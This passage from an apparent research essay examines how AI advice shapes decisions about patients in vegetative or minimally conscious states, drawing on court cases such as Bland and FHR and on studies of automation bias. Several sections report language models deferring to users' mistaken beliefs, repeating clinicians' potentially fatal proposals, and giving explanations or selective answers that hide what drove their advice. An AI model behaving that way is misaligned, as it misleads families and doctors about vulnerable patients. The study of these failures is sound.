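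In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) came closer to that. They compared how GPT-5.5 Thinking and two experienced intensive care specialists predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia, and opened a new chat for every forecast. In this complication, part of the brain loses its blood supply, usually between three and 14 days after a bleed. The 216 patients, at a Turkish hospital, had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery.

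GPT-5.5 and the two specialists forecast the complication using the information available on days 1, 3 and 5. The main analysis covered the 201 patients whose outcome was clear, 60 of whom developed the complication. GPT-5.5's AUC ranged from 0.703 to 0.747, and the specialists' from 0.712 to 0.764. A simple score of brain swelling on the first scan had an AUC of 0.716. GPT-5.5 met the agreed standard for being no more than slightly worse than either specialist.

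That comparison slightly favoured GPT-5.5, which could give any percentage, while the specialists had to choose one of four ranges. When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's answers into the same ranges, its AUC on day 1 fell to 0.666 and it no longer met the standard for that day. Its apparent improvement by day 5 nearly disappeared when they excluded patients who had developed the complication by then.

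GPT-5.5 expressed almost the same confidence when it was wrong (73 out of 100 on average) as when it was right (about 74). About a quarter of the forecasts it made with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong. When the researchers repeated the same question in a new chat, the probability it gave changed by only 3.9 percentage points on average, so asking twice would seldom reveal a mistake.

GPT-5.5 also leaned towards predicting the complication. It missed fewer cases than the specialists, mainly because it seldom rated anyone as low risk. Depending on the day, it gave a low risk to between 3% and 12% of the patients who developed the complication, compared with between 12% and 23% for the specialists. But it also gave a low risk to only 31% of the patients who did not develop it, compared with about 53% for the specialists.

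Neither research team asked the language model whether an unconscious patient would regain awareness, or whether to withdraw treatment. A mistakenly pessimistic forecast would have very different consequences in those cases. A patient wrongly expected to develop a treatable complication gets extra scans and closer monitoring, whereas a doctor or family who wrongly expects a comatose patient never to recover may stop the treatment that would have made recovery possible.

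## Legal decisions that turn on consciousness

In DeTure's third example, a lawyer asks an AI for help with a case about a disorder of consciousness. The case may be about stopping treatment, paying compensation or deciding whether the patient is already dead. Proof of awareness would settle some of these disputes but barely affect others, and the rules differ by country.

### Bland and the Mental Capacity Act

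English law on stopping treatment starts with the case of Tony Bland, who was 17 when a crush at the Hillsborough football ground in 1989 cut off the oxygen to his brain. Three years later he was in a vegetative state and was fed through a tube. His doctors and parents wanted to stop the feeding. The Official Solicitor, who represents people unable to conduct their own court cases, argued that this would be murder.

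In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords ruled that doctors could stop tube-feeding Anthony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. Everyone in the case agreed that he felt nothing. A surgeon had operated on him without anaesthetic because, in the trial judge's words, he was "utterly devoid of feeling of any kind". Lord Keith thought that for a person with no prospect of regaining awareness, living or dying must be "a matter of complete indifference".

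The belief that Bland experienced nothing supported the ruling, because it implied that treatment could not benefit him and that dying without food could not hurt him. The belief was reasonable, since scans showed fluid where much of his cortex should have been. But his brainstem was intact, and theories that place basic feeling there would not rule out pain.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, passed since then, anyone who decides for a patient unable to decide must act in the patient's best interests. This includes considering the patient's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and consulting the family. The basic question is whether it is lawful to give a treatment, not whether it is lawful to stop it (Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court*). In *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), the Supreme Court held that doctors and families who agree to stop tube feeding do not have to ask a court first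 (UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, 2018).

Disagreements about withdrawing treatment go to the Court of Protection. Solicitors Journal's *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier* reports a 2026 appeal about a man whose hospital considered further dialysis futile. According to the article, doctors cannot avoid the court by calling the withdrawal of treatment a purely clinical decision.

### Three recent English judgments

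YD, a 60-year-old man, had a brain haemorrhage in October 2024. In *The Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v YD & Others* (Theis, 2025), both medical experts diagnosed a vegetative state and recommended stopping tube feeding. YD's two partners, who had known him for 20 and 24 years without knowing about each other, both said he had spent decades studying spiritual healing and believed that the mind could heal the body. The judge accepted the diagnosis but ruled that feeding should continue. She thought YD would have seen the small movements that doctors dismissed as reflexes as signs of healing. One of the experts also thought his treatment was not a great burden.

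OQD had been in a vegetative state for 12 years after an assault. His family were convinced that he would have wanted to live whatever the hardships. In *NHS Kent & Medway Integrated Care Board v OQD & Anor* (Lieven, 2026), the judge accepted their evidence but gave it little weight, because he had probably never imagined spending 12 years in such a state. She ruled that feeding should stop.

The third case, decided in August 2026, involved a disputed diagnosis. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), written by barristers, reports that assessors examined FHR, a 28-year-old man, 37 times with three bedside scales. One expert changed her diagnosis from vegetative to minimally conscious after he shed tears and smiled in his family's presence. Judge McKendrick thought a permanent vegetative state was more likely. But he added that if FHR were minimally conscious, this "may even make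 for a stronger best interests case" for stopping treatment, because FHR would be more aware of his pain.

| Patient | Diagnosis the judge accepted | Pain | What the patient would have wanted | Tube feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YD | Vegetative state | Evidence unclear | To continue | Continues |
| OQD | Vegetative state | Unpleasant sensations, which he would not remember | To continue, according to his family | Stops |
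| FHR | Probably permanent vegetative state | Yes | The judge declined to speculate | Stops |

In 1993 a patient's lack of feeling helped to justify stopping treatment, but in FHR's case more feeling would have strengthened the argument for stopping. 39 Essex Chambers expects lawyers to use the argument from FHR's case again. An English lawyer who tries to keep a client on treatment by proving that the client is conscious could therefore help to end the treatment.

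### Pain without awareness

Bland's diagnosis was taken to mean that he felt nothing, but courts now hear the same diagnosis alongside findings of pain. FHR's main expert told the court that FHR was in a permanent vegetative state and that pain must be assumed. Hempsons' *Testing the limits of best interests* describes another patient, QM, who was at the lowest end of awareness but was probably in pain when staff handled her stiffened arms.

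OQD's two doctors seemed to disagree about whether he felt pain until Lieven questioned one of them further and found that they were using "pain" differently. Professor Wade, who gave the second opinion, explained that OQD had lost overall awareness of his situation but could still have unpleasant feelings, which he would not remember. The IASP definition of pain does not require memory, so such a feeling could count as pain. In that case, "without awareness" in the definition of the vegetative state can't mean "without any experience".

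A nurse who assumes that a patient feels pain gives a painkiller, which does little harm if the patient feels nothing, but a judge who makes the same assumption has one more reason to let the patient die. If pain gets the benefit of the doubt, consistency seems to require giving some to pleasure too. McKendrick regarded FHR's tears and smiles as reflexes, partly because nobody could explain why FHR reacted to talk of Allah or his football team but could not stick out his tongue when asked.

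That reason is weak by itself. Sticking out the tongue on request requires understanding the words and controlling the muscles, and crying may require neither. But the judge had other grounds, including deep suction of FHR's airway about every half hour and no realistic prospect of improvement.

### What the patient would have chosen

American courts usually begin with the patient's own choice. If the patient can't express one, relatives decide as the patient would have, which Lissak and Young call substituted judgement. English judges also consider what the patient would probably have wanted, but a best-interests ruling can go against it.

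Nancy Cruzan had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted to stop tube feeding. In 1990 the US Supreme Court assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse such treatment. But it ruled five to four that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence that Cruzan herself would have refused. Friends then came forward and recalled things she had said, a Missouri judge found this sufficient, and she died that December.

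In Florida, Terri Schiavo's husband and parents disagreed about her wishes and her awareness. A judge ruled in 2000 that remarks she had made to her husband and his relatives proved that she would not want tube feeding. Her parents relied on videos in which she seemed to respond to her mother, but the judge heard five doctors and found that she was in a vegetative state. Her brother told Catholic News Agency that a judge had refused the family's request for advanced brain testing. She died in 2005, the year before researchers published the tennis test. Her brain weighed about half what pathologists would expect, which fits the diagnosis but can't show what she had experienced.

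Vincent Lambert, a French nurse, was injured in a road accident in 2008. One team of specialists found him minimally conscious, but later experts found him vegetative. His wife said he would not have wanted to live like that, while his parents opposed ending his tube feeding. French law forbids "unreasonable obstinacy", meaning treatment that is useless, disproportionate or merely keeps the body alive. In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that permanent unconsciousness alone did not make tube feeding unreasonable, and that doctors must give special weight to the patient's wishes. It approved withdrawal for Lambert. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 that this would not breach his right to life, but litigation continued until shortly before he died in 2019.

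### When a brain test could change the ruling

Evidence of covert consciousness would matter most where the law separates conscious from unconscious patients. California's Supreme Court drew this distinction in 2001 in the case of Robert Wendland, who was minimally conscious. It required clear and convincing evidence of either his wishes or his best interests before his wife could stop tube feeding, and it limited that rule to conscious patients. A Californian family might therefore have to prove much more after a positive brain test. In the case of Hannah Capes, whose diagnosis was ambiguous, a judge refused withdrawal without deciding the case on her wishes or interests, even though he thought she was more likely than not in a permanent vegetative state.

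English judges have more freedom to treat the result as one fact among many. McKendrick found further testing would not alter his assessment of FHR's best interests, according to Solicitor News' *Court Rules Treatment Should Stop for Man in Prolonged Disorder of Consciousness*. A test that also let the patient communicate would be harder to disregard, because the 2005 Act requires decision-makers to help patients take part in the decision as far as practicable. A patient who could reliably signal yes or no might report pain or say whether they wanted to go on living. The judge would still have to decide whether the patient understood the question and could weigh the answer.

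Whether a written refusal of treatment applies could also depend on the diagnosis. In England, a refusal binds doctors if it is valid and covers the situation. One that applies only "if I am permanently unconscious" could cease to apply if there is evidence of covert consciousness.

Judges may not get even basic facts about a patient's diagnosis. Celia Kitzinger (2025), who observes Court of Protection hearings, describes a case in which a hospital told the court that a patient had emerged from his disorder of consciousness. At the next hearing the court learned that his rehabilitation centre considered him minimally conscious, and that no suitably qualified expert had assessed him.

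### Compensation for losses a patient may not notice

Emma McDougald's brain lost oxygen during a caesarean section in New York in 1978, leaving her in what the court described as a permanent coma. A jury awarded her $1 million for conscious pain and suffering and $3.5 million for the lost pleasures of life, but the trial judge cut the total to $2 million. In *McDougald v Garber* (1989), New York's highest court held that an injured person needs "some level of awareness" to receive anything for loss of enjoyment. It reasoned that money could not console someone who would never know about it, so the award would only punish the doctors. A dissenting judge argued that the loss is real whether or not the victim notices it.

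In *West v Shephard* (1963), the House of Lords upheld, by three votes to two, an award of £17,500 to a severely brain-damaged woman of 41. The majority held that an unconscious person receives nothing for pain and suffering, which exist only if felt, but receives compensation for loss of amenity, meaning the loss of ordinary activities and pleasures. An English court may still award more to a claimant who has some insight into their condition.

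In New York, a brain test could therefore decide whether a patient receives this compensation. A civil claimant normally has to show that a fact is more likely than not. In the earlier example of the woman with a pressure sore, a positive test left one adviser at 73% and the other, who had started from a lower prior, at 30%. On those figures, only the first would expect a claim to succeed. A lawyer whose AI adviser started from the lower prior might never bring the claim.

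A family may need opposite findings about a relative's awareness or pain, depending on the court. Evidence of awareness helps the family in a New York damages claim, but in the Court of Protection, evidence that the relative is aware and in pain could help the hospital stop treatment the family wants to continue.

### Brain death and Jahi McMath

A genuine response to a command would contradict a diagnosis of brain death under both the American and British definitions. Such evidence would be decisive against that diagnosis, although it might matter little in an English dispute about tube feeding.

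Jahi McMath was 13 when she bled heavily after throat surgery in Oakland, California, in December 2013. Her doctors declared her brain-dead, an independent specialist agreed, and the coroner issued a death certificate. Her mother moved her to New Jersey, where a hospital treated her as alive. The law there does not let doctors declare brain death if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs.

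After Jahi McMath was declared brain-dead, her family filmed her moving a hand or foot, apparently in response to her mother's requests. Alan Shewmon, a neurologist, studied the videos and concluded that she was minimally conscious at times. Sceptics pointed out that movements can arise in the spinal cord, and that nobody had repeated the full examination for brain death. Whether she was alive affected the family's claim against the hospital, because a living child would need decades of paid care. In 2017 a California judge ruled that there was enough evidence for a trial on the question. She died by every definition in 2018, before a trial could settle it.

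### Asking an AI whether a client can suffer

Suppose an English solicitor represents a 34-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state since a surgical error. The solicitor asks an AI whether she can suffer. The AI answers that patients in a vegetative state are unaware and feel nothing, and that her failed fMRI test confirms this. It concludes that she cannot suffer, and adds that she can recover no damages for loss of enjoyment of life.

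| Part of the answer | Assumption behind it | How the solicitor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Such patients are "unaware and insensate" | A definition from 1994 is still current | The cited source is decades old, and the answer omits recent judgments about pain in this state |
| The failed test confirms it | No sign of awareness is a sign of no awareness | The answer gives no figure for how often conscious patients fail |
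| She therefore cannot suffer | Suffering requires awareness of one's situation | The answer never defines suffering |
| She recovers nothing for lost enjoyment | New York's rule applies in England | The answer cites *McDougald* or no case at all, and omits *West v Shephard* |

The second assumption is the hardest to notice, because the test result is real and belongs to the client. But Bodien and colleagues found that such tests often miss patients who can follow commands. A solicitor who accepted the answer might not claim for pain, or might not arrange the repeated bedside examinations that could show that the client is minimally conscious.

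An AI could also be too quick to see suffering. It might tell the solicitor that one in four such patients is conscious and that the client is therefore probably in distress. The first claim overstates a finding about following commands, and it doesn't support the second. A more useful answer would be that nobody can yet rule out unpleasant experiences in a patient like her, that her test result changes the probability only slightly, and that English law compensates her for loss of amenity either way.

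A model could pick up all four assumptions from old textbooks and American judgments, so finding them in an answer would not confirm DeTure's conjecture.

### What courts require of AI-assisted evidence

Experts in the cases of YD, OQD and FHR relied on bedside scales and medical records, and the judges weighed no AI analysis of brain activity. Existing rules on AI in court are general. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023, warns that chatbots' answers about the law often draw heavily on American law, the mistake in the last row of the table.

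In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had put forward false citations. In one, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who fail to check AI research against authoritative sources risk sanctions, including contempt proceedings. Checking whether a case exists takes minutes, but it would not reveal that a summary citing only real sources had left out the recent ones.

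In August 2025 a committee of the US federal judiciary published a draft rule for machine-generated evidence presented without an expert. Judges would apply the same reliability test that they apply to expert opinion. Federal judges often ask for a scientific method's error rate when they assess it, and nobody can yet give a firm error rate for an EEG program that detects covert consciousness.

### AI in disputes about futile treatment

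Doctors may call a treatment futile because it is very unlikely to work, or because it would leave the patient with too poor a quality of life. Prince and colleagues argue that AI could help with disputes over either judgment. It could better predict how likely a treatment is to work, although people would still have to choose the probability below which it is not worth giving. In disputes about quality of life, a program could list where the family and doctors disagree about facts and where they want different things.

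The second idea would have helped little in YD's case. The hospital's lawyer called tube feeding "qualitatively futile" because it could not restore him to consciousness. Theis held that it was not futile, because it kept him alive. They agreed about what feeding would achieve, so a more accurate forecast would not have reduced their disagreement.

Prince and colleagues also recognise that an AI may simply add a third opinion to a dispute between two sides. They want doctors or courts to keep final responsibility.

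### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Relatives misjudge a patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases, according to research that Prince and colleagues cite. Some researchers have therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose. Early versions used characteristics such as age and sex. Critics object that such an estimate reflects what similar people want, and that following it does not respect the patient's own choice.

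Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a personalised version trained on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and earlier decisions. It remains hypothetical, and nobody has shown that it would do better than relatives. Even a perfect record of past wishes could mislead, since about 30% of people change their preferences about end-of-life care over time.

If most men of YD's age would refuse tube feeding in a vegetative state, a predictor based on population data would predict that he would too, and only someone who knew about his spiritual beliefs would expect otherwise. A personalised predictor might have found those beliefs in his writing. OQD, however, had probably never thought about living for 12 years without recovering, so nothing he wrote would have addressed it. Lieven identified the same problem in the evidence from OQD's family. A program can still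 produce a confident percentage by drawing on what other people have written.

American courts that require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's own wishes would have good reason to reject a prediction based on other people. An English judge could consider the prediction alongside the family's evidence, but would want to know how much of the prediction was based on the patient.

A predictor also needs a description of the patient's state, which can include an assumption about consciousness. Someone might accept years of tube feeding if they would feel nothing and their family took comfort from visiting, but refuse it if they would be in pain. Someone else might want to live only if they could still hear their children. If the program describes every vegetative patient as unaware, it predicts only what the patient would want if unaware. The family could ask for two predictions, one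 assuming that the patient feels nothing and one assuming that the patient may feel pain. If the predictions differ, the family and the judge need to know how certain the diagnosis is before they rely on either.

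## How AI advice changes a decision without the user noticing

People who ask an AI about a patient usually make the decision themselves, after comparing the answer with what they already know. An assumption behind the answer can influence them even if they check each sentence and find it true.

### Omissions and options

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her husband, who has been in a vegetative state for two weeks since a car crash. The chatbot replies that many such patients remain disabled and that only a minority become fully oriented within a year. Both statements agree with the TRACK-TBI results, but the answer omits that 78% of the patients in that study regained consciousness. She could check both statements, find them correct, and still be much more pessimistic than the study justifies.

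The list of options can mislead her in a similar way. If the chatbot asks whether she would prefer "aggressive treatment" or "comfort care", she may never learn that doctors can continue treatment for two weeks and then reassess. Language models choose different opioid doses when the options in a question change, and a model's list of options may sway a person just as easily.

### Numbers that act as anchors

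Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion a person encounters. When that figure or opinion comes from a machine, anchoring overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when the person's own evidence contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

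| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the image in every case, so they could have relied on their own reading of it. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI product did not exist.

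People also adjust their judgements of others' emotions to match an AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the trials in which the AI's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% of those in which it matched. An earlier study, *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, showed people videos with biased AI estimates of the speakers' emotions, and the viewers' impressions shifted in the direction of the bias.

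Participants in these experiments judged which feeling a face expressed, much as a nurse judges whether a grimace means pain. The nurse's patient, however, may feel nothing at all, and the nurse has even less to check the AI's answer against than the participants did.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Training in using AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to receive error-free suggestions and the others to receive suggestions with serious errors inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

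A biased prior pushes every answer the same way, so random mistakes are a poor model of it. Jabbour and colleagues used a closer model in a randomised study summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026). They gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI, and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Images meant to explain the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect.

Seeing an AI's sources may not protect a doctor from bad advice either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources and judging whether the sources supported it. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they abandoned 23 right answers while correcting 110 wrong ones.

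In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so hard questions may have both made doctors unsure and made poor sources look convincing. Still, a doctor treating an unresponsive patient could be misled in the same way. The 1994 task force's statement about vegetative patients is genuine, and it would seem to support an answer that such a patient needs no pain relief.

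However, doctors don't follow AI blindly. In one of the trials that *AI Consilium* reviews, GPT-4 did well on its own, but giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. Another randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists in ordinary clinics had adopted a chatbot's assessments. Specialists who had its help wrote notes that were almost impossible to tell apart from other specialists' notes, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

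That is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about errors. A chatbot that usually agrees with specialists would change their notes little, and bad advice about a few patients would barely affect the average.

### Explanations that persuade

Fluent prose might make wrong advice more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested this with 623 people who had no medical background. Each person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI classified ten of the photographs correctly and two wrongly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points,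 after people saw the AI's output.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, people who read them still gained 7.7 points overall. If the two effects stayed the same size, the AI would do more harm than good if it were right less than about 61% of the time. The overall gain is an average, so patients of a kind the AI consistently misjudges could still be worse off.

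An image classifier made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote the explanation afterwards, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation given was that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole did look unusual, so a reader who compared the text with the photograph would have found it plausible but learned nothing about why the classifier had gone wrong.

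A language model's explanation of its advice can leave out what led to that advice. If a sceptical word in a patient's notes led the model to recommend a weaker painkiller, it could still justify the choice by citing the risks of opioids. A doctor who checked those risks would find them real, and might not notice that the word had affected the recommendation.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, in which they typed up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong AI predictions barely affected their accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they know, but for less experienced users the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

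That result is weaker than it looks, because the doctors' first diagnosis without the AI was right only 11.5% of the time, which left few right answers for wrong advice to change. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. After adjustment for other differences, the share of people who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation using breast-cancer risk estimates from a language model, also found that more training had a protective effect.

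Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI in this way was 19 percentage points higher if they saw its advice before forming their own view. But the 153 doctors were divided among eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

Experience may protect doctors less from being swayed by AI advice when the patient is unresponsive. A doctor who suspects melanoma can have the mole tested, and after many such cases has good reason to trust their own judgment. Neurologists don't get this feedback when they judge whether a vegetative patient is in pain, because no laboratory test can settle the question.

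### Slanted writing assistants

AI can also influence people while they write. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Some had an AI assistant that suggested ways to complete their sentences, which the researchers had slanted towards one side.

People who had used the slanted assistant expressed views closer to its position in a survey afterwards. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. Similar arguments had less influence when people only read them.

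Most participants did not notice the bias in the suggestions or its effect on them. The Transmitter reports that many called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci, quoted in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, was surprised because such warnings had worked against misinformation in earlier research. A notice on a hospital's chatbot that its answers may be biased might therefore have little effect.

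The participants were writing about politics, and a survey straight after the task can't show whether the change lasted. But doctors already have reason to use AI drafts when explaining end-of-life care. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, explanations that doctors had revised from AI drafts received higher ratings. Those ratings don't measure the effect on the doctor, who may edit the sentence "he is not suffering" to make it kinder and end up more certain that it is true.

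### When the user's belief steers the model

Users also influence the model. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations between a simulated patient and six language models. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient was convinced of a wrong answer and stressed whatever supported it, but still mentioned the facts against it. After three rounds, the model chose one of four answers.

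Accuracy fell in all six models. GPT-4o dropped from 82.3% to 73.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64% to 25%, the same as guessing. Telling the models to watch for the patient's bias gave little consistent help. Passing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model for the diagnosis worked much better.

Zuo and colleagues also report that, in every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief. This is weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy, because a model that picked at random among the three wrong answers would match the belief in a third of its errors.

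All six models are now old. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 difficult published cases. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

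When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often than before, by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 26% of the clinician's proposed next steps that expert raters thought could be fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78%. Good reasoning from the clinician helped every model, though partly because the models could copy the right diagnosis from the list.

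A doctor may not notice the influence of an AI's advice, because an AI that repeats the doctor's own opinion can seem to be giving an independent second opinion. Suppose a doctor thinks a comatose patient has a 75% chance of a poor outcome (odds of 3 to 1) and mentions this when asking an AI, which agrees. If the doctor treats the agreement as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 (an invented figure), the odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the AI would have agreed with whatever the doctor wrote, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 75%.

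Lopez and colleagues found that three of the newer models recovered the lost accuracy when the prompt stated that the clinician was uncertain. Families in distress seldom say they are uncertain. Stanford Medicine Magazine's *Who's training whom?* describes a message that a doctor wrote to challenge ChatGPT, in which the wife of a man with advanced dementia says that without a feeding tube "we'd be leaving him to starve to death". She then asks what choice there is, which assumes that the feeding tube is the only acceptable one.

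A hopeful daughter might write that her father squeezed her hand when she mentioned the baby, so he must be coming back. Her despairing brother might write that their father is gone and the hospital is only torturing him, which is contradictory because a man who is truly gone can't be tortured. A model that followed each user's belief would encourage her to wait and him to stop treatment, even though the patient and the scans are the same. Each could then show the other a calm, well-written answer in support. Neither Zuo and colleagues nor Lopez and colleagues tested questions like these, so it is unknown how far current models would go along with the siblings.

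### Families who use chatbots in intensive care

Families have good reason to ask a chatbot, because doctors are busy and relatives often hesitate to ask them again. In *Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, one parent whose mother was a medical specialist had learned from her which questions to ask. The parent hoped AI could do the same for others, because "not everyone has a mother with that kind of network".

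Researchers have hardly studied what happens when relatives do this. Bosco, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Tools for Information, Communication, Support, and Family Engagement*, reviewed 32 studies of digital tools for the families of adults in intensive care. They sorted the tools into six categories, including websites, decision aids and video visits, but none for chatbots.

The most direct evidence comes from a children's hospital in Texas. Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, gave 14 parents ten minutes each with a chatbot that had information from their child's medical records. About 17% of the parents' questions were about prognosis. Doctors checked all 1,225 of the chatbot's sentences and found eight minor errors. Parents liked the chatbot, and half of the 12 who answered a question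 about the future would have preferred it to their usual sources.

This result is reassuring about false statements, but checking an answer sentence by sentence can't reveal an omission. The answer to the woman whose husband was in a vegetative state would have received a perfect score.

In *Can Large Language Models Support Family Communication in the Intensive Care Unit?*, Yildirim, Demiray and colleagues (2026) put 25 common questions to five models. Two specialists rated most of the answers highly accurate, and Claude Sonnet 4.0 averaged 5.66 out of 6. The researchers got the questions by asking the models what families often ask, so the list probably contained few pleas like the brother's or the daughter's. Neither study measured whether a chatbot changed what a family decided about treatment.

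### Why the error may go unnoticed

A woman who still feels pain during a caesarean can contradict bad advice within seconds, but a patient in a vegetative state cannot. If nurses withhold a painkiller on AI advice that he is unaware, his records will look the same whether or not he was in pain. If doctors withdraw treatment because of an AI's pessimistic prognosis, the patient's death prevents anyone from finding out whether he would have recovered.

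Second opinions normally offer some protection against a wrong prognosis. Suppose three doctors each wrongly judge 20% of recoverable patients to be hopeless, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of the three would be wrong about only 10% of these patients. The doctors would also disagree about 48% of them, which would prompt a closer look. If all three instead follow the same AI, which is wrong about 20% of these patients, the majority is also wrong about 20%, and the doctors never disagree. A family that moves the patient to another hospital doesn't get an independent opinion if that hospital uses the same model.

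No published experiment appears to have measured shared errors of this kind across hospitals. The concern comes from other fields. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that even a small bias can have large effects once a model repeats it in billions of conversations. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* makes a similar point about political opinions.

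Doctors' mistakes are also correlated, because doctors read the same textbooks and train one another. In the early 1980s, a second opinion would often not have helped a newborn who faced surgery without pain relief. The arithmetic therefore overstates how much safety is lost when doctors start using the same AI model.

### Doctors' own hidden assumptions

A fair comparison between AI and doctors must also account for doctors' biases. Nolan, Balch and colleagues note in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* that relatives and clinicians often fail to honour the wishes of patients who can't decide for themselves, partly because they project their own biases. A doctor who thinks life with a severe disability is not worth living may give a family a bleak prognosis without mentioning that belief, and the family will be no more able to spot it than in a chatbot's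 answer.

A model's assumptions are easier to test than a doctor's. Researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only one detail, such as whether the patient has grimaced. A doctor would remember the case, guess the purpose of the test and perhaps answer more carefully than usual. Hoffman and colleagues had to recruit more than 200 trainees for their study of racial bias, and a patient still can't learn from the result what their own doctor believes.

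Correcting a model can also be quicker than changing medical practice. Doctors were slow to change how they treated newborns' pain, whereas a developer can replace a model everywhere in a day. But somebody has to suspect the fault first, and a test that includes only patients who can speak would not find a bias about those who can't. A new version can also introduce a fault just as quickly, so a test the hospital ran in March may not apply to the model it uses in June.

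## Testing an AI for a biased prior and using its advice

A hospital can test whether an AI misjudges patients who cannot speak by giving it pairs of written cases that differ in only one feature. The hospital then checks whether the AI's advice changes by the right amount.

### Writing matched cases

Researchers who test for racial bias usually change only the patient's race, and the advice should stay the same. A test for bias about consciousness is harder to design, because a report of pain or a response on EEG is real evidence and should change the advice. Clinicians who are not running the test should therefore agree beforehand on the right answer to each version of a case. A hospital might use pairs like these.

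| Version A | Version B | What should happen | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis is "vegetative state" | The diagnosis is "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" | The same advice, because the two names mean the same condition | The older name brings older beliefs about pain with it |
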